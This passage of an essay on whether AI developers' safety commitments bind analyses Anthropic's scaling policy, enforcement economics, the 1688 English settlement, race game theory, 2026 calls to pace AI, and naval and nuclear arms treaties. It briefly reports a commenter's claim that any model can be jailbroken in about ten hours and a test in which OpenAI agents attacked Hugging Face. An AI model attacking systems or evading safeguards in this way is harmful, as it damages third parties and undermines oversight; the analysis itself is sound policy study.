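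A commenter on his post, who reported many earlier conversations with Anthropic staff about the policy, doubted that the defences mattered much. The commenter thought anyone could jailbreak essentially any model with about ten hours' work, which would hardly delay a serious weapons project, but admitted to having spent perhaps five hours on the question. Even if the defences are weak, the policy could still have caused the company to build them.

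Karnofsky thinks a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable, and he considered some of the same policy's goals out of reach. People understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers at higher levels of capability. He saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it just as much. Staff did not respond with more urgency. They could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

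The threat of a pause also gave Anthropic a strong incentive to find that its models had not crossed any of these lines, because the policy would otherwise have forced it to stop or slow down alone. Karnofsky says he felt that pressure, though he does not think the company judged unreasonably. The policy's third version dropped the implied promise to pause. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he expects a company that made the promise only to look good to abandon it once keeping it hurt the business.

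## The view that only outside power binds

A stricter view than Karnofsky's is that a promise binds only when someone else can impose a serious loss on whoever breaks it. Customers and staff have some of this power because they can leave after a broken promise, but people who hold this view think such losses are usually too small to stop a company with a lot to gain. They trust parties that can inspect the company and take away something it needs.

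### The price of breaking a rule

A self-interested company keeps a costly rule when

c ≤ pF + R

Here c is the cost of keeping the rule, p is the chance that someone finds and punishes a breach, F is the penalty, and R is the expected loss of trust and business.

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated the size of a punishment as one public choice and spending on police and courts, which affects the chance of catching offenders, as another. According to Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Becker valued an offence to the offender at

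p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the gain, f is the fine, and U is how much the offender values a given sum. For an offender who cares only about the average outcome in money, this comes to Y − pf, so the offence pays whenever the gain exceeds the expected fine. A company also has R to consider.

Suppose the law requires Larch, the invented company from the earlier example, to test its model Heron for a month before release. The delay would cost $50 million in lost sales. The regulator has a 20 per cent chance of catching and punishing a breach, the fine is $100 million, and Larch expects a breach to cost it another $10 million in lost business. Breaking the rule then costs Larch 0.2 × 100 + 10 = $30 million on average, which is less than the cost of the delay, so it releases early.

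If the regulator hires more inspectors and p rises to 40 per cent, the expected loss reaches $50 million, which is just enough to make Larch wait. Doubling the fine to $200 million would also make Larch wait, as would a quicker test that cuts the cost of the delay to $30 million.

Doubling a fine costs the public much less than doubling the number of inspectors, but Stigler pointed out that very large fines can backfire. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000, so penalties have to rise with the size of the offence. If Larch already faced the maximum fine for filing a report late, skipping the test as well would not increase its fine.

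The chance of detection can matter more when the fine is already large. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same kind of condition to India's data protection law. In its example, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a failure could bring a penalty of 2.5 billion rupees and another 1 billion in reputational damage. The company complies if the chance that it fails and is punished is above 2.9 per cent. The main limit on compliance is therefore the regulator's capacity to detect breaches. The penalty is the legal maximum for a failure of safeguards, but the other figures are illustrative, and the result depends on the penalty being 25 times the annual cost of complying.

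The company can also influence p. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models an AI vendor that chooses how easy its system is to audit before a customer decides whether to adopt it and how closely to monitor it. The system's auditability and the customer's monitoring both affect whether anyone has usable evidence after something goes wrong. An AI company that keeps few logs can lower the chance of punishment without breaking any rule about the model itself, unless the law also specifies what it must record.

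Regulators need a reason to look for the breaches that matter. Stigler gave the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which reported inspecting 12,625 plants and settling 213 cases about the labelling of furs and textiles in the 1966 fiscal year. It had no measure of whether this was the right amount of enforcement. An AI regulator could report how many frameworks it had received without finding out whether anyone followed them.

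### When the technology becomes more valuable

A law that works when a company is small can stop working as the company grows. Suppose Larch's sales increase tenfold in three years. A month's delay now costs $500 million, but the fine is still $100 million because the legislature has not changed the figure set in the statute. Even if the regulator caught every breach, Larch would lose only $110 million by breaking the rule. At the original 20 per cent chance of punishment, the fine would have to be $2.45 billion to make Larch wait.

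R may grow as well, because a larger company has more business to lose. If R also rose tenfold, to $100 million, certain detection would still cost Larch only $200 million. Some compliance costs fall over time, for instance when engineers find cheaper ways to run a safeguard, but each week of delay usually costs more as sales grow.

A legislature can tie the maximum fine to a company's turnover, as the European Union has done for AI. The maximum then rises with sales, but not with the value of a model that the company uses only for its own research. That value may be large even if the company sells nothing.

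### How Parliament bound the English Crown

The classic case of a ruler bound by others is England after 1688. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) begins with the point that the same rule has different effects depending on whether the ruler can readily change it. This also applies to any company that can revise its own framework.

The Stuart kings, who ruled for most of the seventeenth century, borrowed money and often changed the terms afterwards. In 1617 James I raised almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the loan, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. In 1640 the Crown seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London. The early Stuarts also dismissed judges who ruled against them.

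These kings had a reason to protect their reputations because they wanted to borrow again. North and Weingast thought this reason was too weak when a ruler was fighting for survival, since he needed money immediately and might not last long enough to need another loan. It also weakened when he found another source of money. In the late thirteenth century, for example, Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. In the inequality, a war raises c and a new lender lowers R.

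In 1688 William of Orange invaded from Holland and James II fled. Parliament gave the crown to William and his wife Mary, but on new terms. Only Parliament could now authorise new taxes, and it soon gained the right to audit government spending. The Crown could no longer dismiss judges, or call and disband Parliament, at will.

North and Weingast gave several reasons why lenders trusted the new arrangement. The Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. After 1694 the Bank of England managed the government's loans, and it would have had to stop payments if the government stopped paying interest, so a default would have cut off the government's supply of money. William had a reason to accept these limits because Parliament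 gave him enough revenue to fight a major war against France. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

Later researchers doubted that the settlement had won lenders' trust so quickly. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. Britain also did not borrow more cheaply than European countries with weaker property protections. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

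Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, asked why Parliament would protect lenders when most of its members were landowners, who could have gained from a default through lower land taxes. He argued that lenders were safe when the Whigs held enough power, because the party united landowners and financiers in a coalition that voted together on religion, foreign policy and finance. When the rival Tories took over in 1710, the government had to pay more to borrow, and the Bank of England's share price fell by 20 per cent in about four months. In 1711 the government converted short-term navy debts into shares of the new South Sea Company, without giving creditors the choice they had had with earlier companies.

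Stasavage also used interest rates from 1690 to 1730 to estimate that full Whig control of Parliament lowered rates by about two percentage points compared with full Tory control, though he had data on few loans. In *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage, 2007), he later dated the consolidation of the financial revolution to 1715, when a long period of Whig dominance began.

In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) replied that interest rates are an incomplete measure of trust. Lenders who distrust a king mostly lend him less, or nothing, and loans that are never made don't appear in interest-rate data. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693, but it had £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715.

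Cox thought the most important change was that Parliament now granted the king revenue for limited periods. Parliament had granted James II most of his revenue for life. It granted William the customs duties for six months, then for another six, and then for periods of one, four and five years. Cox estimated that the revenue Parliament could cut off, discounted for the time before it could do so, was worth 7 per cent of the Crown's income under James and 69 per cent under William and Mary.

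The interest rates suggest that lenders did not trust the settlement at once, but they are weaker evidence that it failed to restrain the Crown. Stasavage's objection is harder to answer, because it implies that a veto protects a promise only when its holders would lose from a breach. For the same reason, a regulator with full legal authority over an AI company would not make the company keep its framework if the regulator also wanted it to go ahead.

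### Penalties small enough to use

North and Weingast thought the threat of removing the king helped hold the settlement together. Cox disagreed, because deposing a king was dangerous, and even cutting off his money during a war could mean losing the war. Parliament increasingly used its control over money to force the king to dismiss ministers whose advice it opposed. The risk was low enough for Parliament to do this repeatedly, and it usually did not have to carry out its threat to withhold money.

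Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a related argument about regulation in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They arranged a regulator's sanctions in a pyramid, with the mildest and most common at the wide base:

1. The regulator tries to persuade the company to comply.
2. It sends a formal warning.
3. It imposes a civil penalty, such as a fine.
4. It seeks a criminal penalty.
5. It suspends the company's licence.
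6. It revokes the licence.

The regulator moves up the pyramid when a company resists and back down when it cooperates. Persuasion works better when the company knows that harsher sanctions are available. But a regulator whose only sanction is closure will rarely dare to use it, and companies will know that they can get away with minor breaches. Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules and the state approves them and punishes breaches. A law that made safety frameworks enforceable in this way would still draw on companies' expertise, but companies could no longer revise the rules alone.

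AI regulators mostly lack the severe penalties at the top of the pyramid. In the United States and the European Union, a company does not need a general licence to train a frontier model, so regulators have none to suspend. Ordering a company to shut down a model that hospitals and banks depend on would also hurt those users, much as cutting off the king's money in wartime would have endangered the country. A regulator could more credibly threaten to stop the company from adding customers or to make it disable one dangerous function.

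### What outsiders still control

Several outside parties can still restrict a developer that already has its models, but none of them controls everything it needs.

| Lever | Who holds it | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip designers and manufacturers, and governments that restrict exports | Expansion, and eventually the replacement of old chips | Use of chips the developer already has |
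| Cloud and power | Cloud companies, electricity suppliers and the authorities that permit data centres | Training and use at the sites they supply | Use at sites the developer owns and powers itself |
| Insurance | Insurers and the reinsurers behind them | Activities that the developer or its customers will not risk without cover | A developer that can pay for its own losses |
| Large purchases | Businesses and government agencies | Some of the revenue that pays for further development | Use inside the company, or sales to less demanding buyers |
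| Court orders | Judges, usually after a regulator or injured party sues | Specific conduct, including use inside the company | Harm that happens before a case is decided, or conduct no law forbids |
| Market access | Governments and their regulators | Sales within their territory | Training and internal use elsewhere |

Cox's distinction between temporary and permanent revenue also applies to cloud contracts and chips. A cloud contract that expires every year gives the cloud company regular chances to set conditions, as the customs grants gave Parliament. A chip that a developer has bought is more like revenue granted for life. Chip suppliers therefore have more control over next year's models than over this year's, although a developer that is growing quickly may need new chips just to serve its customers.

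The suppliers also have reasons not to act. A cloud company that cuts off a developer loses the rental income and, if it owns shares in that developer, may lose its investment. The inequality c ≤ pF + R applies to the cloud company too, so it will enforce a costly condition only if failing to do so would cost it more. A government can raise the cost of that failure by making the cloud company liable, but then the outcome depends on whether the government is willing to punish it.

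Business customers have a more direct interest in safety because they bear the costs when a model fails in their products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that invests in safety because it can charge those customers more for access. In this analysis, competition among the customers generally leads the provider to invest more. Audits and fines increase the investment further, but they reduce the profits from using AI and so might slow its adoption. The analysis assumes perfect enforcement, or p = 1 in the inequality. Customers also care mainly about their own costs. A bank, for example, might pay for a model that makes fewer errors with its accounts, but it has little reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

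Insurers can make a company pay for the risks it poses to strangers, but only to the extent that the law makes it liable. They can inspect a client and charge it more for poor safeguards, as insurers of nuclear plants do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found little sign that the major AI developers are judgment-proof (too poor to pay the damages a court might award). A bigger obstacle is proving who caused the harm. If many AI systems from different companies interact and cause a loss, a court would probably not hold any one developer liable under current law, so an insurer would have little reason to charge for that risk.

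Some of these levers also weaken as a developer grows, because it can build its own data centres, design its own chips and cover its own losses. North and Weingast thought that the English opposition to the king would probably have failed in the 1640s if he had already had a standing army.

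## The view that commitments bind only when rivals share them

A developer that holds back a dangerous model loses sales and research time, while its rivals can go on building models that are just as dangerous. Some people conclude that a commitment to hold back will last only if those rivals make it too. A company may sincerely want to keep its promise and still break it, because holding back alone hurts the company badly and makes the world little safer.

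### Two kinds of race

Suppose Larch, the invented company from the earlier examples, has one rival, Alder. Each has a stronger model nearly ready and must decide whether to release it now or wait for better safeguards, without knowing what the other will do. The scores below rate each outcome for each company, counting both its profits and its own fear of a disaster, with Larch's score first.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the scores look like this:

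| | Alder waits | Alder releases |
|---|---|---|
| Larch waits | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Larch releases | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Larch does better by releasing, whatever Alder does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if Alder waits, and 2 instead of 0 if Alder releases. Alder is in the same position, so both release and get 2 each, though they would have gotten 4 each if both had waited.

A conditional promise doesn't help here. If Larch promises to wait provided Alder does too, Alder can make the same promise, release anyway and get 5. Larch can predict this, so it releases too.

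The only difference in an assurance game is that releasing while the other company waits is worth 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the releasing company thinks a rushed model could cause an accident that would ruin it too.

| | Alder waits | Alder releases |
|---|---|---|
| Larch waits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Larch releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Alder now expects Larch to wait, it prefers to wait as well, because 4 is more than 3. The promise holds without a regulator. But if each expects the other to release, both will release, since waiting alone still scores 0. If p is the chance that Alder waits, Larch should wait only when

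4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means p must be at least two-thirds. This gets harder with more rivals. Suppose Larch has four, waiting pays off only if all of them wait, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all four wait is about 66 per cent, so Larch releases.

An outside penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If a company is fined 2 for releasing while the other waits, its score falls from 5 to 3. Repetition can also help, as it did in the tariff model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. A company that breaks the agreement gains 1 in that round, but loses 2 in every later round if both go back to releasing. Repetition works only if the other company notices the breach and can still respond. A developer that used its head start to have AI build ever better AI might already be too far ahead for that.

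### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the company's main reason as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all acted together but nobody gains by acting alone. The level of risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If Anthropic stopped and others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic says it would lose its ability to do safety research.

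Anthropic's earlier policy had an escape clause, but Williams and Freund point out that the new version changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others fell short, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do so too, or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters in an assurance game because each company acts on what it expects the others to do, so a company that says it will wait at first gives its rivals a reason to wait.

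Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they agreed the collective action problem was real, and preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also thought that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

Karnofsky, who led the revision, rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that he does not think of the race as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a lone pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also exploit a lone pause, so his claim distinguishes the race from one only if these companies would refuse a joint pause too. Suppose Alder is behind, doubts the danger and thinks a joint pause would keep it behind.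 Its score when both wait might then be 1 instead of 4. It would prefer that both companies release, which gives it 2, so it would refuse a mutual promise to wait unless Larch or someone else added a penalty or some payment.

Karnofsky also doubts that a company could persuade governments to act by pausing unilaterally. He describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic was in this position with its ASL-3 safeguards. More than nine months after activating them, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high. A company that stopped then might seem to be raising a false alarm. Williams and Freund, by contrast, think a pause could have been a credible signal that pushed others to act.

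Karnofsky did not name the companies he had in mind, so his claim is hard to check. Within seven months, though, the heads of several of Anthropic's rivals had said they wanted to slow down.

### The calls for joint restraint in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on missile treaties. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company said the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine. In July, employees of AI companies called for joint restraint in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

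In September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies had to improve their models more slowly, without halting training altogether. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

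He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours, as Miller (2026) reported in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the plan, according to Loupia (2026) in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold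 new capabilities from the public. Customers would then get new models later, while the companies kept building better ones for themselves.

The companies have since acted differently. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a real competitive cost. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the training delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026),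 a repost of commentary hostile to Amodei's plan.

At least two companies held back while a competitor carried on, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody will accept restraint alone. This is weaker evidence that commitments bind, because OpenAI and Anthropic each described a new decision that they could reverse, not an old commitment that had forced them to stop.

Anthropic also set itself a new rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving the capabilities of later models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented such measures as first steps towards a law. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

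Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If AI needed six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, six such waits would add only twelve weeks. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a delay can set a company back a lot and still do little about the danger. This is what one would expect from the collective-action argument when a company acts alone.

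Amodei thinks one company's restraint can spread to others through what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators suggests this kind of pressure can work without a law. The pressure is probably weaker for a long pause, which would be a much bigger sacrifice for a rival than admitting a few evaluators.

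OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's November essay. The company wants limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and wants developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI argued that shared standards were essential to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. Both leading developers say they want a shared limit, as players in an assurance game would. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, since it gains most when its rivals believe it and wait.

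### Obstacles to a shared limit

Larch needed to be two-thirds sure that Alder would wait, and AI companies have little reason to be that confident about their rivals. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, Free Press Journal reports. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, because they could see how a company trains its models. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that companies have not given evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators would also have to tell rivals enough to reassure them without revealing how the models work.

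OpenAI has suggested basing thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and says it will publish its own progress. A common measure would make cheating easier to spot, but only if companies tested their models on the same texts and outsiders checked the results, including those for models the companies use only internally.

Companies may also break the law by agreeing to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, which raises serious problems under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Loupia cites a European precedent from 2021, when the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust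 beyond the legal minimum.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, criticized the idea. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Other current and former officials thought existing law already allowed companies to cooperate on safety. The official guidance that Mondaq discusses covers technical information about cyber threats, such as an engineer's warning to a competitor about a security flaw. It does not settle questions about the pace of development, such as whether executives may agree on when to train their next models.

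Private parties can sue as well. *The Buist lawsuit*, an analysis that Hetzscholdt (2026) credits to ChatGPT, reports that a plaintiff filed an antitrust case against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google six days after Amodei's September essay. The case may fail, but the prospect of such lawsuits makes it riskier for companies even to discuss a joint limit. A law that required every developer to wait would largely avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal.

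An American law would not stop developers in China. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If every American developer delayed by six weeks and Chinese developers did not slow down, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

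Those restrictions might buy time for a slowdown, but they also make China less likely to join one. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The two governments have agreed to talk about AI safety, but they are still far from a shared limit.

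### The Washington Naval Treaty

Rivals that already had a powerful technology once agreed to give some of it up. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning or building new battleships. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by listing 66 capital ships he wanted the three countries to scrap. Capital ships were the large battleships and battlecruisers at the centre of each fleet. The United States would give up 30, including 15 still under construction on which it had already spent more than $330 million.

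Five powers signed a treaty in February 1922 that kept most of this plan. It limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships:

| Country | Limit in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage but accepted 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in places such as the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, which made it harder for either to attack Japan.

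The treaty changed what the navies did. In 1924 the United States sank the battleship *Washington*, which was about three-quarters complete, as a target. It's less clear how far the treaty overrode what the governments wanted. Congress had asked for naval talks before the conference, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. The governments wanted to spend less but did not want to fall behind, which resembles an assurance game. Many of their admirals wanted the ships whatever their rivals did.

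A battleship took years to build and was very hard to hide, so the Washington Naval Treaty could work without inspectors. Foreign naval officers could watch the shipyards and read the published budgets. A country that cheated would also have restarted a race with the United States, which had the money to outbuild anyone. Smaller violations were easier to miss. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, British officials discovered that it was well over the permitted weight. An AI company's training run is more like the *Gorizia*'s extra weight than a new battleship, because outsiders may learn about it only by accident.

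The treaty also shifted competition to ships that it restricted less. It allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so navies began building cruisers up to that size. The United States and Britain failed to agree on a limit at Geneva in 1927. The 1930 London treaty allowed the United States 18 of these heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. AI companies could respond similarly to a limit on one stage of training by putting the spare chips into a later stage or into running more copies of their existing models.

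Japanese opponents of the limits considered the lower ratio humiliating and dangerous, and the London treaty made them angrier. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister who had approved it. The army seized Manchuria the following year, and the politicians who had favoured cooperation with Britain and the United States lost ground. By 1934 Japan was demanding equal limits, which the other two would not accept. In December it gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, compared with the treaty limit of 35,000.

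The treaty could restrain Japan only while its leaders preferred a shared limit to an open race. By the mid-1930s, Japan resembled the rivals Karnofsky describes, which would refuse a joint pause. The notice period still gave the other navies two years to prepare, whereas an AI company can usually revise its own framework without warning its competitors.

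## Did arms treaties restrain the states that already had the weapons?

The Washington Naval Treaty required its strongest members to give up ships they already had, and its limits lasted fourteen years. Three later treaties on weapons of mass destruction have lasted much longer, and each treated existing owners differently. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognized five states as having nuclear weapons and called on them to negotiate disarmament. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required every member to destroy its biological weapons but set up no inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required members to destroy their chemical weapons and did set up inspections.

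### A promise to negotiate

Under Article IX of the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that definition. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections of their nuclear plants. Article VI asks every member, including the five, to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or warhead limit and has no provision for inspecting arsenals. Argentine critics called the result "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

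In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever allows a state to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven in 1996, and the president's casting vote decided the ruling. It held that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but that the court could not decide about a state whose survival was at stake, which is the situation for which nuclear states say they keep the weapons. The judges also went beyond the question and agreed unanimously that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament, so endless talks would not be enough. The opinion was only advisory, so no state had to act on it.

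In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, sought an enforceable judgment by bringing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Six of them had not accepted the court's jurisdiction and did not agree to appear, so only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead. The court dismissed all three in October 2016 without considering whether the three governments had negotiated in good faith. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because the governments could not have known that they were being accused of a breach. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and another casting vote decided it. A few months later Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction, acting alone, much as a company does when it revises its own framework. The new terms exclude cases about nuclear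 weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear states also take part.

The five states have far fewer warheads than they once did, but the world total nearly doubled in the first sixteen years of Article VI, from below 40,000 when the NPT took effect in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. It fell steeply after that, as the Cold War eased. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, puts the total at 12,187 in January 2026. Much of the fall came through separate agreements between Washington and Moscow.

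The latest decline in warheads was also limited to retired ones. In the year to January 2026, the number of retired warheads fell by 185, while the number available for military use rose by 131 (SIPRI 2026). Kristensen and Korda expect states to add new warheads faster than they dismantle old ones soon. All nine nuclear-armed states are strengthening their arsenals. In 2021 Britain raised its own ceiling from 225 warheads to 260 and said it would no longer publish how many it had.

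Four countries have given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. South Africa built six and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991, so it may have joined because it had already chosen to disarm. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads that Moscow still largely controlled, and sent them to Russia under pressure from both former superpowers. The treaty's cut-off date for recognition as a nuclear state probably helped with those three, because they could join only as non-nuclear states, but it did nothing to make the five recognised nuclear states disarm.

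Members review the Non-Proliferation Treaty every few years, but they can adopt a final document only by consensus, so any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block criticism of itself. The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without a final document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a conference on the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian power station it occupied. In 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues. That might make agreement easier to reach, but the agreement could still demand little. Geo News' *UN nuclear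 nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that by the last day of the 2026 conference, the draft no longer directly called for the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits.

### The states that had no bomb

The NPT has a better record with the countries that promised never to build a weapon. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. Defenders of the treaty say inspections let governments see what their neighbours are doing and make cheating harder.

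Most of those countries might never have wanted a bomb, though. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's record of joining other international treaties to estimate how inclined it was to accept this kind of commitment. NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than non-members with similar inclinations, and the difference held up in several versions of the analysis. Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that the treaty had reduced the spread of nuclear weapons and had not merely attracted states that would have abstained anyway.

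CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that, of 13 quantitative studies, six linked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The paper doubts that statistics can show whether the treaty had an effect at all. One difficulty is that a government's general attitude to treaties may reveal little about how badly it wants a bomb. Another is that almost every country has joined, and the few that stayed out, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, had unusually strong reasons to want nuclear weapons.

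Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, their finding is about states without nuclear weapons, so for an AI framework it is closer to evidence about companies that have not yet built a dangerous model than about companies that have.

### New START and its expiry

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in total, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Unlike Article VI, it set numerical limits and a deadline, and it let each country inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year.

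New START changed the behavior of at least one state that already had nuclear weapons. To meet the treaty's limits, the US Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, 56 in all. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to convert the submarines to carry more missiles again, but barred the Navy from committing the money before March 2026, just after the treaty was due to end. Congress evidently wanted the extra missiles but waited for the limits to expire. The reduction was modest, since the submarines kept five-sixths of their tubes.

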